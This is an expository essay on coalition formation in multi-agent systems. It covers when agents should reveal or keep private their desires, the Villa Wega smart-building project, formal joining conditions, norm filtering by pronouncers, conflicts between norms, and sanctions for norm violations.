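# Joining a coalition as a strategic agent: revealing desires, keeping them private and revising assessments

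## Agents, desires, assessments and coalitions

An agent is anything that chooses actions to get what it wants, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. A coalition is a group of agents that act together under shared norms or agreements. An agent that joins a coalition gets help from the other members but is also bound by rules, some of which forbid things it could have done alone. Sooner or later, a rule or joint decision goes against what a member wants. The member can then tell the others what it wants, hoping they will help or change the rule. It can also say nothing and reconsider its estimates of what its remaining options are worth.

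An agent that reveals its desires when joining a coalition gives other members knowledge they can use against it. If it revises its assessments based on what others tell it, it may be misled by someone who gains from doing so.

### Desires and assessments

The usual way to write down an agent's desires is to rank outcomes from best to worst. Someone going into a meeting might prefer a room at 21 degrees to one at 20, and either to one at 25. When it also matters how much better one outcome is than another, decision theorists replace the ranking with numbers called utilities. Rankings are easier to obtain than utilities. *Coalition Formation*, which proposes a way for programs that do not necessarily trust one another to team up, needs only a ranking from each program and assumes that no program knows another's ranking. Most protocols of the time required utilities that were comparable across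 agents, or even identical.

Economists usually say "preferences" where this account says "desires". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces the practice of defining human values in terms of preferences back to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. This practice leaves out much of what matters to people. For example, a ranking of temperatures does not record whether someone wants a cool room because of a fever or the heating bill, and colleagues who knew the reason might find a better remedy than turning down a radiator.

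For something like temperature, the ranking often has one best value, and other values rank lower the further they are from it. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) gives each coalition member an ideal point, and a member votes for a proposal if it is closer to that point than the status quo is. An agent whose ideal is 18 degrees, in a room at 16, would vote against a move to 21, because 21 is three degrees from the ideal and 16 is only two. In a looser version of the model, the distances determine only the probability of a yes vote, which is probably closer to how people behave.

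An assessment is an agent's estimate of how likely an action's outcomes are and what they are worth to the agent, whereas a desire is about the outcomes themselves. The standard way to combine likelihood and worth is expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over its possible outcomes, p(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest sum of p(o | a)u(o) over all outcomes.

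*Networks of Influence Diagrams*, which sets out a formalism for modelling what agents believe about one another's decisions, illustrates the sum with a small election. Three agents, Alice, Bob and Carol, vote to choose one of themselves as chair of a committee. Alice is the current chair and keeps the post if the vote is a draw. Each agent gets a utility of 2 from being chair. Alice also gets 1 if she loses but has voted for the winner, because she wants to look good. Bob and Carol dislike Alice and get −1 if she wins, so they benefit from agreeing on a candidate.

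For simplicity, suppose that Bob would be that candidate, that Alice knows this, and that without an agreement Bob and Carol each vote for themselves. Let p be Alice's estimate of the probability that Bob and Carol have agreed. If Alice votes for Bob, he wins whether or not they have agreed, and she gets 1. If she votes for herself, she gets 0 if they have agreed and 2 if they have not, because one vote each is a draw. Her expected utility from voting for herself is therefore 2(1 − p). Even if her desires stay the same, a change in her assessment of Bob and Carol can change how she should vote. At p = 0.3, voting for herself has an expected utility of 1.4, so she should do that. At p = 0.7, it has an expected utility of 0.6, so she should vote for Bob.

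Alice knows that her best vote depends on what the others do. A strategic agent also considers how others will respond to what it says and does. Bob could be such an agent. If Carol came to believe that Bob does not mind Alice winning and will vote for himself regardless, Carol would have to vote for Bob to avoid a draw, which would give Alice another term. So Bob has a reason to hide how much he dislikes Alice.

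### Coalitions and norms

*Coalition Formation* defines a coalition as "a temporary association between agents to reach joint goals". Lybäck (1999) writes in a master's thesis, *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems*, that an agent that obeys a group's norms can count as a member of the group. Lybäck distinguishes norms from coalition agreements, which members expect to be followed less strictly and can renegotiate much faster. Some agreements cover a single joint action and end when it is over.

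A norm is a rule of a coalition that forbids, permits or requires actions of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various members in different situations. Some computer scientists, such as Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008) in *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, instead treat norms as an agent's expectations about how other agents will behave. The two senses are connected because members who keep to a rule are easier to predict, and that predictability is part of what a newcomer gets in return for the options it gives up.

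Norms are typically conditionals. Odelstad and Boman (2003), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, write a norm as a statement about an agent's circumstances followed by what the agent may, must or must not bring about. Their example is a team of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid, each with a protected zone of nine squares around it. One norm is, roughly, that if the zones of two robots do not overlap, neither robot may move so that they overlap by two or three squares. The norms determine which states are permissible for an agent, and the agent chooses the one it likes best.

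Whether an agent can break a norm depends on how its designers have built the system. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) distinguishes hard constraints, which leave the agent no choice, from soft ones, which let it choose whether to comply. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, favour soft constraints because not every agent will follow the norms and the system has to deal with those that do not. Under their definition of the field, the normative system also specifies how, and how far, agents can modify the norms, which matters more to a newcomer. An agent that says what it wants may get a norm changed if members can modify it, but otherwise can hope only for help within the existing norm.

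This literature took shape in the 1990s around the practical problem of getting programs to work well as a group while letting each decide for itself. Magnus Boman, a computer scientist in Stockholm, used decision theory to ask how norms should enter the calculation an agent makes before it acts. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes one result as a method for enforcing norms on "supersoft" agents, which work with vague and imprecise information. Boman and Harko Verhagen also developed the idea of a pronouncer, an outside service that evaluates an agent's options and returns advice. They contributed a paper on norms and pronouncers to *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a 1999 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence on how much agents should decide on their own.

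The other source of these ideas is the game theory of private information. In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which each player knows its own payoffs while the others have only probabilities for them. In such a game, stating one's desires is itself a move, and a listener has good reason to ask what the speaker stands to gain by it. Boman asked what an agent should do once norms limit its choices, and with Harsanyi's framework one can also ask what the agent should reveal to the other members.

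### The meeting room at Villa Wega

*Artificial Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Intelligent Buildings* (Boman, Davidsson and Younes, 1999) describes a system of software agents that controls lights and radiators over the electrical network in Villa Wega, a three-storey research laboratory in Ronneby, southern Sweden. Each person has a Personal Comfort agent, which holds that person's preferences. Each room has a Room agent, whose goal is to save energy. Environmental Parameter agents read the sensors and operate the equipment. A badge system shows who is in which room.

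The meeting room has two 1,000-watt radiators and stays at 16 degrees when empty. It hosts about five meetings a week, each lasting about two hours. Before a meeting, the Personal Comfort agents of the people due to attend negotiate a temperature, and the Room agent delegates reaching it to the agent that controls the radiators. Since people do not always attend the meetings in their calendars, the Room agent can check the badges about five minutes after the start and call a new negotiation among the agents of those who came.

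The Room agent must also make assessments. Boman and colleagues model its problem with four possible actions, each using a different amount of energy, and five possible gaps between the outside temperature and the desired one. The room can end up too warm, too cold or as desired. The agent needs a probability for every branch. Boman and colleagues concede that such precise values are "awkward and unrealistic in many situations", and they were looking into methods that would accept vaguer ones.

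In *Multi Agent Based Simulation*, Davidsson (2000) describes several methods that the project tried or considered for settling on a temperature when Personal Comfort agents have different preferences. The Room agent can average the preferred temperatures, count only those of the manager or of visitors, or pick at random. A third agent can mediate, or the agents can bargain across meetings, with one offering to accept the other's temperature next time if its own is used today. Averaging treats each reported temperature as a true preference, which is harmless as long as nobody exaggerates.

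Villa Wega is a real building, and the project tested the control software it intended to install there, but mostly in simulation. Fitting out the whole building would have cost too much, so the software ran against a computer model of the building and its occupants. Each simulated person was defined by a few parameters, such as usual arrival time and the rooms they tended to visit. In the building itself, the project mainly tested whether signals over the power lines were good enough to control devices such as radiators. The energy savings of up to 40 per cent that Boman and colleagues report therefore come from simulations. The project measured comfort as the gap between the conditions a person had asked for and the conditions in the room, an evaluation Davidsson calls "rather primitive". Because the occupants were simulated, the project offers no evidence on what members do when they are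 unhappy with the agreed temperature.

*Smart field test* (Jelsma, Kets and colleagues, 2002) describes a Dutch project that tried a similar arrangement with office workers. For six weeks, about 25 people in an open-plan office near Petten could enter their comfort preferences once an hour, and software agents represented them in setting the heating. Interest faded quickly. Eighteen of the 23 test users cast 98 votes between them, and the users reported no gain in comfort. This was largely because the building needed active heating only in the early morning, before anyone arrived, and had no cooling that the system could switch on. Votes could hardly change the temperature, so the low turnout is weak evidence about what people would disclose where disclosure makes a difference. The users also clearly rejected the idea of seating people by comfort preference, as incompatible with their working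 relations. That reaction does apply to other workplaces, where people mostly cannot choose to form a coalition with those who share their preferences.

From here on, the example has three members, who want the meeting room at 18, 21 and 23 degrees. These numbers are invented, and so is the norm that, once the group has settled on a temperature, nobody touches the radiators or windows until the meeting ends. Members could break this norm, since Boman and colleagues insist that people must always be able to overrule the agents by hand. If all three members report their desires truthfully and the Room agent averages them, it sets the room to 20.7 degrees. That is close to what the second member wants, but 2.7 degrees too warm for the first and 2.3 degrees too cold for the third.

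### Two things a new member can change

Suppose the newcomer is the member who wants 18 degrees, and the others do not yet know what it wants. If it says nothing, the Room agent averages the other two temperatures and sets the room to 22.

When the newcomer speaks up, it changes what the others know. The average drops to 20.7, and the others might also propose taking turns or relax the norm so that the newcomer can open the window beside its chair. The newcomer need not change its own assessments, because it was right to think 22 degrees too warm for it.

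Now suppose that the newcomer keeps quiet and learns instead that the member who wants 23 misses about half the meetings. When that member is absent, the second negotiation brings the room to 21. The newcomer had expected 22 degrees every time but now expects 21 about half the time, so its assessment of belonging to the group improves. The others have learned nothing about it. Its desires haven't changed either, and it would still say 18 if asked.

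One kind of revision is harder to classify. After an hour at 21 degrees, the newcomer may find that it is comfortable. If it had misjudged how 21 would feel, it has corrected an assessment. If being with the others has made it care less about temperature, its desires have changed. The two look the same from outside, and the newcomer itself may not be able to tell them apart.

The two moves also affect each other, though neither requires the other. A member that says what it wants usually gets a reply it can learn from. An offer to take turns, for instance, shows that the others expect to keep meeting. A member that stays silent can still give its desires away. Colleagues who see the newcomer take off its jacket at every meeting will form a fair idea of what it wants, even if its Personal Comfort agent has not told them.

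## Deciding whether to join, stay or leave

The newcomer at Villa Wega has to decide whether to belong to the group before it can tell the group what it wants or keep that private. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2004), in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, model that decision for programs that can join and leave groups as they choose. In this model the agent decides whether to join. Earlier researchers had treated entry from the group's side, with someone selecting members for their capabilities, as Lopez y Lopez (2003) notes in *Social Power and Norms*, the doctoral thesis behind the model.

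### What membership helps and what it hinders

The agent starts with the relevant norms, which are the group's norms that address it. Its responsibilities are everything these norms require it to bring about. It compares these responsibilities with the contributions it would receive. Some contributions come from norms that oblige other members to do things that benefit the agent. The rest are rewards for following the norms that address it.

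The agent then goes through its own goals and picks out those that the contributions would help and those that the responsibilities would hinder. It joins if

imp(M, B) ≥ imp(M, H)

Here B is the set of goals helped and H is the set of goals hindered. M is the agent's motivations, the preferences that make some goals matter more to it than others. The function imp assigns a set of goals a whole number for its importance. López y López and colleagues call this formula the social satisfaction condition. They write that the goals helped must be more important than the goals hindered, but the formula also lets the agent join when the two are equally important. They assume that a suitable imp exists and do not explain how to calculate it.

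Suppose, for example, that the meeting group has two norms besides the one on radiators and windows. Members comment on drafts that colleagues circulate before a meeting. They also take turns writing the minutes, and whoever writes them picks the hour of the next meeting. These norms affect four of the newcomer's goals, whose importances are invented.

| Newcomer's goal | Importance | Effect of joining |
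|---|---|---|
| Get comments on its drafts | 6 | Helped, because colleagues must comment |
| Catch an early train home | 2 | Helped, by the reward for writing the minutes |
| Work in a cool room | 4 | Hindered, by the norm on radiators and windows |
| Keep afternoons free for its own work | 3 | Hindered, by commenting and writing minutes |

If the importances add up, joining helps goals worth 8 and hinders goals worth 7, so the newcomer joins. Adding them is an extra assumption, and it can be wrong. For example, if the newcomer wants the early train mainly to get more time for its own work, the sum counts some of the same benefit twice.

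### Staying after the first reason has gone

Suppose the newcomer finishes its main project and the importance of getting comments drops from 6 to 4. Membership now helps goals worth 6 and still hinders goals worth 7, so the newcomer would not join today. But as a member it may have formed ties to the others, and López y López and colleagues describe four that can keep it in the coalition.

One reason to stay is an unfulfilled commitment. An agent that joins a credit bureau to get a loan has what it wanted once the money arrives, but it has to stay until it has repaid the loan. Similarly, the newcomer might stay to write the minutes it agreed to write.

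Another is reciprocity, which applies in the model only if another member has followed a norm that benefited the agent and that norm carried neither a reward nor a punishment. Without the second condition, the agent would owe gratitude to members who were only avoiding a penalty. Colleagues who commented on the newcomer's drafts meet both conditions, since nothing in the example rewards or punishes them for commenting.

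An agent may also stay to support others. It may belong to a smaller circle whose members help one another without expecting anything back, and one of them may need help.

Finally, another member may coerce the agent into staying. In the model, this works if that member can block a goal that matters to the agent at least as much as all the goals its responsibilities hinder. If the head of the laboratory threatens to refuse the newcomer a promotion worth 9, the newcomer stays, because 9 is more than 7. But if importances add up, this test requires too large a threat. Staying leaves the newcomer only 1 worse off on balance, so a threat to a goal worth 2 would be enough to make leaving the worse choice.

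The other three ties have no weights. The model uses "or" to join the reasons for staying, so one small unreturned favour counts as a reason to stay however much the agent loses by being a member. The model also leaves out some reasons Lopez y Lopez lists for why people remain in a society, such as knowing of nowhere else to go or being unable to predict how a move would affect them. An agent with poor assessments could stay in a bad coalition for either reason.

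The condition also does not compare one coalition with another. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) includes that comparison by treating the choice as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. A division of the agents into coalitions is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another coalition or work alone.

Guo and colleagues calculate a coalition's value by taking the best score any member has on each skill, averaging these scores, and subtracting a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. The members split the result equally. In one example, three agents are each strong in a different skill. Each member gets 0.10 if the first two form a pair and 0.02 if all three join. By the same formula, the first agent gets 0.31 working alone, so it should join neither coalition. It would miss this if it checked only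 that the pair's value is positive.

Guo and colleagues also ran 2,400 rounds of coalition formation with agents based on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The outcome was stable in 41.8 per cent of cases with ordinary prompts and in 73.2 per cent when a five-step prompt led the agents through the comparison. These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. A stable coalition also need not be a good one, because an agent that makes the same mistake whenever it compares its options will stay where it is.

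### Adopting norms without following them

When an agent joins a coalition, it adopts all the relevant norms, meaning that it recognises them as its responsibilities. It may still break them, because it decides whether to comply each time a norm applies, and its motivations may have changed since it joined.

The entry condition therefore includes duties that the agent may never perform. If the newcomer plans to open the window whenever it likes and expects to go unpunished, joining interferes only with its free afternoons, which are worth 3. It would then join groups that a more obedient agent with the same goals would refuse.

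Other members can break norms too, so their contributions are uncertain. Suppose colleagues comment on the newcomer's drafts 70 per cent of the time. Weighting the importance of comments by that probability, as in an expected utility calculation, gives 0.7 × 6 + 2 = 6.2, which is less than 7, so the newcomer should now stay out. Joining is worthwhile only if colleagues comment at least five times in six.

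If members can break norms and remain members, it is less clear who belongs to the coalition. Lybäck describes a definition by obedience, under which an observer could check each agent's behaviour against the norms and draw up a single list of members. The newcomer would no longer be on the list once it opened the window. Lybäck contrasts this objective coalition with a "subjective coalition", in which each agent keeps forming its own opinion of who is cooperating with it and on what. Even after signing a contract, agents should keep monitoring whether the others comply with it.

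In a subjective coalition, members can disagree about who belongs. The member who wants 21 degrees may overlook the open window because the newcomer writes helpful comments, while the member who wants 23 may stop treating the newcomer as a partner. The objective definition suits a designer who can see what every agent does. The subjective definition better fits an agent inside the coalition, which has only its own observations and can misread what others are doing. Lybäck's only experiment, with a simulated football team, does not test how often agents make this mistake.

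The model of López y López and colleagues leaves this question open. When an agent joins a society, the model updates only that agent's record of the societies it belongs to. The other members' records matter at least as much to the newcomer, because members who do not regard it as a partner are less likely to read its drafts.

### Joining when desires are private

The newcomer also has to judge what kind of agents will join with it. Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay (2025), in *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods*, study this problem as a two-stage game about a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Each player starts with one unit of money and contributes all or none of it. Each unit contributed pays every player γ, which is less than 1. If Q players contribute, each contributor ends up with γQ and each non-contributor with 1 +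 γQ.

Each player puts a weight λ on its own payoff and 1 − λ on the lowest payoff in the group, so a player with a high λ is relatively selfish. Each player knows its own λ, but knows only that every other player's λ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

In the first stage, each player decides whether to join a coalition, and everyone then learns how many have joined. In the second stage, the members vote on whether to contribute. The majority's decision binds all of them, and a tie counts as a yes. Players outside the coalition decide for themselves.

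Suppose a player deciding whether to join expects Q contributors, including itself. If it contributes, its own payoff and the lowest payoff are both γQ, so their weighted sum is also γQ. If it keeps its unit while the others still contribute, its own payoff is 1 + γ(Q − 1) and the lowest is γ(Q − 1), which gives a weighted sum of λ + γ(Q − 1). Contributing is therefore at least as good when λ ≤ γ.

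The game has an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Ball and colleagues focus on another, in which players with λ ≤ γ join and vote to contribute, while the rest stay out and keep their money. Joining therefore shows the others only that a player's λ is no higher than γ, not its exact value.

Ball and colleagues illustrate this with three players whose weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At γ = 0.5, the first two join and contribute, and each ends up with 1, the amount it started with. The third stays out, keeps its unit and ends up with 2, so it receives all of the monetary gain. At γ = 0.7, all three join and each gets 2.1.

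The vote protects members if the coalition turns out to be too small, because they know its size before they vote and can refuse to contribute. At γ = 0.3, for example, it takes four contributors for each to get back more than it put in.

The experiment had 108 participants, mostly students at Virginia Tech, in groups of six that changed every round. They played eight rounds without coalitions and then twelve with them. In the last twelve rounds, the experimenters assigned each participant a λ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and used it to calculate payoffs. Coalition members contributed 94 per cent of the time and outsiders 24 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for all participants in the first eight rounds. Only 12 per cent of participants voted to contribute when they were alone in the coalition, but 94.7 per cent did when all six had joined.

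The overall gain in contributions depended on γ. Combining the reported rates for members and outsiders gives a contribution rate of about 51 per cent with coalitions at γ = 0.3, up from 31 per cent without them. At γ = 0.7, the rate rose only from 78 to about 80 per cent. Even the gain at γ = 0.3 may not be entirely due to coalitions, because the rounds with coalitions always came second and also introduced the assigned weights.

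Participants' decisions to join also depended on λ much less than the theory predicts. At γ = 0.3, only those with a λ of 0.2 should have joined, but 45 per cent of them did, compared with 58 per cent of those with a λ of 0.5 and 38 per cent of those with a λ of 0.8. Across the experiment, meeting the condition λ ≤ γ raised the probability of joining by about 20 percentage points. Joining is therefore only weak evidence of what an agent wants. Because the experimenters assigned the weights, the results do not show whether people's own desires would predict joining any better.

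A coalition's demands on its members also affect whether players join. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports a laboratory experiment in which few players formed a coalition when its rules required members to take full account of the benefits they brought one another.

### Benefits that depend on what the agent says

In the membership model, the agent determines its benefits from a list of norms, and in the two-stage game every player knows γ. Agents in real coalitions seldom have such certainty. *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* reports that people contribute less when returns are uncertain, though they contribute more when they can form a coalition.

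The benefits also depend on who the partners are. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven language-model agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without that option. Agents based on GPT-4o chose the group with sanctions 97.5 per cent of the time and contributed 13.7 of their 20 tokens on average. Those based on o1-mini chose it 28 per cent of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. Both models are now outdated, but they played under the same rules, so a newcomer could not have predicted its benefits from the rules alone.

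Sanctions may not make partners more reliable. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens among humans but lowered them slightly among language-model agents.

Deciding whether to join is also hard for an agent that knows its partners well, because what it says can change what they offer. After the newcomer's project has ended, membership helps goals worth 6 and hinders goals worth 7, so if it were deciding whether to join now, it would stay out. But if it first told the group that it wanted 18 degrees, and the group let it open the window beside its chair, membership would no longer hinder its goal of a cool room. The comparison would then be 6 against 3, and it would join.

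Disclosure can also worsen the newcomer's terms. With the original importance values, membership helped goals worth 8 and hindered goals worth 7. Colleagues who knew both totals could give the newcomer extra duties that raised the hindered total to 8, and membership would still meet the condition for joining.

The newcomer therefore has to work out the condition separately for each thing it might say, using its assessment of how the others would respond. It also has to decide when to speak. If it speaks before joining, it can still reject a bad offer, although the others will remember what it told them. If it waits until it is a member, it may already have made commitments to the group, such as agreeing to write the next minutes.

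## How coalition norms filter an agent's actions

After joining, the newcomer still chooses its own actions, but the coalition's norms rule some out. In Magnus Boman's design, an outside service, rather than the agent, checks each action against the norms, and the agent receives only the result.

### The pronouncer

When an agent at Villa Wega faces a decision, it sends the problem to a service that Boman and colleagues call a pronouncer. The pronouncer evaluates the options and normally returns the action with the highest expected utility for the agent. It can also apply norms to its advice to take account of the group's utility or exclude actions that carry too much risk.

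Designers prepare templates for the decisions they foresee, because Boman and colleagues think formulating the problem would be extremely difficult for the agent. The agent then fills in the numbers. The template for heating the meeting room has 60 paths, one for each combination of its four actions, five temperature gaps and three results. If the template is a decision tree, the pronouncer works backwards from the ends of the paths until each action has a single expected utility.

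Agents would get answers faster if each carried its own decision module, but this would make them much larger, and the hardware in the building had little memory. To see whether a pronouncer would be fast enough, Boman and colleagues ran the heating problem 10,000 times with each of three decision tools on a 167-megahertz workstation. The slowest tool, SMILE, took 7.31 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.48, which is easily fast enough for heating a room. The times include entering the numbers and evaluating the problem, but not sending messages to the pronouncer or checking norms.

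In Boman's design, as Lybäck describes it, norms either modify the basis of the decision or filter out unwanted actions. Suppose a Room agent values running both radiators at 0.80 and running one at 0.74 (all numbers in this example are invented), and its coalition wants to save electricity. If a norm lowers the value of running both by 0.10, to 0.70, the pronouncer recommends running one. It makes the same recommendation if the norm instead removes running both from the list of actions.

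On a very cold day the two methods can give different results. If running both radiators is then worth 0.95 and running one is still worth 0.74, the deduction lowers the value of running both to 0.85. The pronouncer therefore recommends running both, while the filter still excludes it. A deduction guarantees compliance only if it is larger than any advantage the forbidden action could ever have. Filtering only requires checking whether an action breaks a norm, which suits the supersoft agents Boman had in mind, whose information is vague.

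Boman's agent does not necessarily reason about the norms, as Lybäck points out. If it receives only the recommended action, it does not learn what better action the norms removed or how much it lost, which it would need to know to judge whether a norm is worth complaining about. The pronouncer has the agent's values, so the agent has already disclosed its desires to whoever runs the service.

### The best of the permitted acts

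Odelstad and Boman turn the filter into a formal rule, under which the agent chooses the act it prefers most among those the norms permit. For an agent ω in state s, let Δ(ω, s) be the set of permitted acts. The agent chooses from

Γ(ω, s) = {x ∈ Δ(ω, s) : x ≿ y for all y ∈ Δ(ω, s)}

Here x ≿ y means the agent likes the result of x at least as much as the result of y. The rule therefore requires only a ranking, not utilities. If several acts tie for first place, a separate tie-breaking rule picks one.

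Δ contains every act that the agent is able to perform and the norms do not prohibit. What a norm prohibits depends on its form, and Odelstad and Boman distinguish seven forms, taken from Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl's work on types of rights. Suppose a member who likes cool air finds the window open. Under one form, members may shut the window or leave it as it is, but may not open it, so this member can leave it open. Under another, members must see to it that the window is shut, so leaving it open is also prohibited.

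In the waste-collecting robot example, each robot moves one square north, south, east or west and wants to collect as much waste as it can. Suppose one robot has nine units of waste on the square to its east, six to the north, four to the west and two to the south. Another robot stands three columns to the east in the same row, so their three-by-three protected zones touch but do not overlap. Moving east would make the zones overlap by three squares, which the norms forbid, so the first robot goes north and collects six units instead of nine.

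If the other robot stood two rows further north, moving east would create an overlap of only one square. The norms permit that, so the robot would collect all nine units. The same norms reduce what it collects by three units in one position and by nothing in the other, so an agent cannot tell from a norm's wording alone how much it will lose by following it.

The robots' norms can also leave a robot with no permitted move. Suppose it has one neighbour directly to the east and another directly to the north, so that its zone overlaps each of theirs by six squares. One norm forbids it to move onto a neighbour's square, which rules out east and north. Another requires a robot whose zone overlaps another's by six squares to keep an overlap of at least four, which rules out west and south because either move would reduce one of the overlaps to three. Odelstad and Boman allow designers to add a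 further act, doing nothing, which would be permitted here because both overlaps would stay at six. They chose these norms to show how the formalism works, without claiming they are sensible.

### Belonging to several coalitions

An agent may belong to more than one coalition, and Boman and colleagues note that each membership can narrow its choices a good deal. Suppose the Room agent can choose among four acts before a meeting. It values running both radiators at 0.80, running one at 0.74, bringing in warm air from the corridor at 0.50 and doing nothing at 0.30.

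The agent first joins a coalition that forbids running both radiators. It then joins a second, which forbids all heating before people arrive but does not count corridor air as heating. Finally, it joins a third, which forbids bringing in corridor air because that cools the corridor. This coalition also forbids doing nothing, because its members want a warm room.

| Coalitions joined | Permitted acts | Best permitted act | Value | Further loss |
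|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | Both radiators | 0.80 | – |
| First | One radiator, corridor air, nothing | One radiator | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| First and second | Corridor air, nothing | Corridor air | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| All three | None | – | – | – |

The loss from each coalition's norm depends on the order in which the agent joins. If it had joined the second coalition first, it would have lost 0.30 at once, and the first coalition's norm would then have caused no further loss, since the second already forbids both radiators. An agent deciding whether to join a coalition should therefore calculate the loss from the new norms given the ones it already has.

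When the agent belongs to all three coalitions, Δ and Γ are both empty, and the rule yields no recommendation. The room will still be at some temperature when the meeting starts. If the program stops, the agent has in effect done nothing, which breaks the third coalition's norm.

### Resolving conflicts between norms

The third coalition forbids both corridor air and doing nothing, which in effect requires the agent to use the radiators, but the second coalition forbids using them. In *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe how such conflicts paralyse agents that always comply. In their example, one norm forbids everyone to share any information with a certain agent, and a later norm obliges everyone to share one particular item with all agents, so everyone must break one norm or the other.

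They resolve the conflict by narrowing one of the norms, exempting either the item from the ban or the agent from the obligation. A program detects the conflict by checking that both norms cover the same act by the same agent, that their conditions can hold together and that they are in force at the same time. It then adds the exception and leaves the rest of the narrowed norm in place. A policy set in advance determines which norm to narrow.

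In the heating example, the second coalition could permit heating in the half hour before a booked meeting. The agent could then run one radiator during that time and get 0.74. But Kollingbaum and colleagues assume a single record of all the norms, which suits one organisation that manages them. Separate coalitions have no common manager, so someone would have to persuade the second coalition to make the exception.

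The agent could also resolve the conflict by leaving a coalition. If it leaves the second, it can run one radiator and get 0.74. If it leaves the third, it can bring in corridor air and get 0.50. Leaving the first does not help, because the other two together still forbid all four acts.

If the agent can neither change the norms nor leave, it can try to break as few of them as possible. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a way to do this for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent first keeps the acts whose expected number of violations is within a set tolerance, or, if there are none, those with the fewest expected violations. It then picks the most rewarding act that remains. In the heating example, running both radiators breaks two norms and each of the other acts breaks one. With a tolerance of zero or one, the agent would run one radiator, and with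 a tolerance of two it would run both. According to the thesis, the choice of tolerance may be somewhat arbitrary. Counting violations also treats every norm as equally important, so the rule would be a poor guide if one coalition wanted to save a little electricity and another wanted to prevent a fire.

Ranking the norms by importance avoids that problem, but some conflicts arise within a single norm. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulate an autonomous ship with a duty to protect merchant vessels from pirates. Pirates attack four vessels at once, and the ship can reach only one in time. The same duty applies to all four, so ranking duties can't determine which vessel to protect. Over 1,000 simulated cases, the ship did better when it chose by expected gain, which combines the ransom at stake with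 the chance of arriving in time, than when it went to the nearest or most valuable vessel.

In another of their simulations, a ship with limited fuel and urgent orders to return to base loses a sailor overboard. A policy that weighs rescue against returning on time can be tuned to perform well on average, but in some cases it turns the ship back after spotting the sailor. This violates the norm that rescue becomes a duty once the person is in sight. A policy that abandons the search when fuel runs low, but never abandons a sailor it has spotted, performs almost as well. Jones and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to know how people's preferences change with the circumstances. They did not ask people what they would want the ship to do, so the human judgements in these cases are the researchers' own assumptions.

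They also distinguish norms that contradict each other from norms that merely cannot all be met with the available acts. Designers can often find contradictions before an agent starts work, but the second kind of conflict may appear only in a particular situation. The heating conflict is of the second kind. If the room next door is already warm, the agent could satisfy all three coalitions with a fifth act, proposing to move the meeting there. An agent that finds every act on its list forbidden should therefore look for more acts before deciding which norm to break. Boman's templates make this difficult because designers fix the list of acts in advance.

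### Norms that an agent can break

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* objects that Boman's agents always obey the decision module. They cannot break norms, so nobody can sanction them. The thesis argues that this makes the method less useful where agents can break contracts and outcomes are uncertain. The objection applies to the software agents, but people at Villa Wega could always turn off a light by hand, whatever the agents had decided.

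Many designers prefer norms that agents can break at the risk of a sanction. Suppose each coalition notices half of all violations and imposes a sanction of 0.20 for each one it notices. The expected sanction for each broken norm is then 0.10.

| Act | Value | Norms broken | Value after expected sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiators | 0.80 | First and second | 0.60 |
| One radiator | 0.74 | Second | 0.64 |
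| Corridor air | 0.50 | Third | 0.40 |
| Nothing | 0.30 | Third | 0.20 |

The agent now runs one radiator and accepts the risk of a sanction from the second coalition. With sanctions, the agent has a ranking of actions again instead of an empty list. Sanctions also make the second coalition's norm ineffective, since the agent would break it even without the third coalition. The second coalition would need a sanction above 0.48 to get compliance from an agent that belongs only to the first two, because running one radiator is worth 0.24 more than corridor air and the coalition notices only half of all violations. The first coalition's norm would need a sanction above 0.12 if no other norms were in force. A coalition that does not know what its members want can easily set a sanction too low, or so high that it deters violations it would have welcomed.

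Violations can be welcome for several reasons. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish four types of intentional violation, which they call disobedience:

- In direct disobedience, the agent hopes to escape notice or thinks the gain is worth the sanction. A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner.
- In a justified exception, the agent has a good reason and expects no sanction. The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical help.
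- In civil disobedience, the agent breaks the norm openly, accepts the sanction and argues that the norm should change. Activists post images that a platform bans, because the ban also blocks information about breast cancer.
- A troll breaks the norm for show. A car always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants people to see that fines do not matter to the rich.

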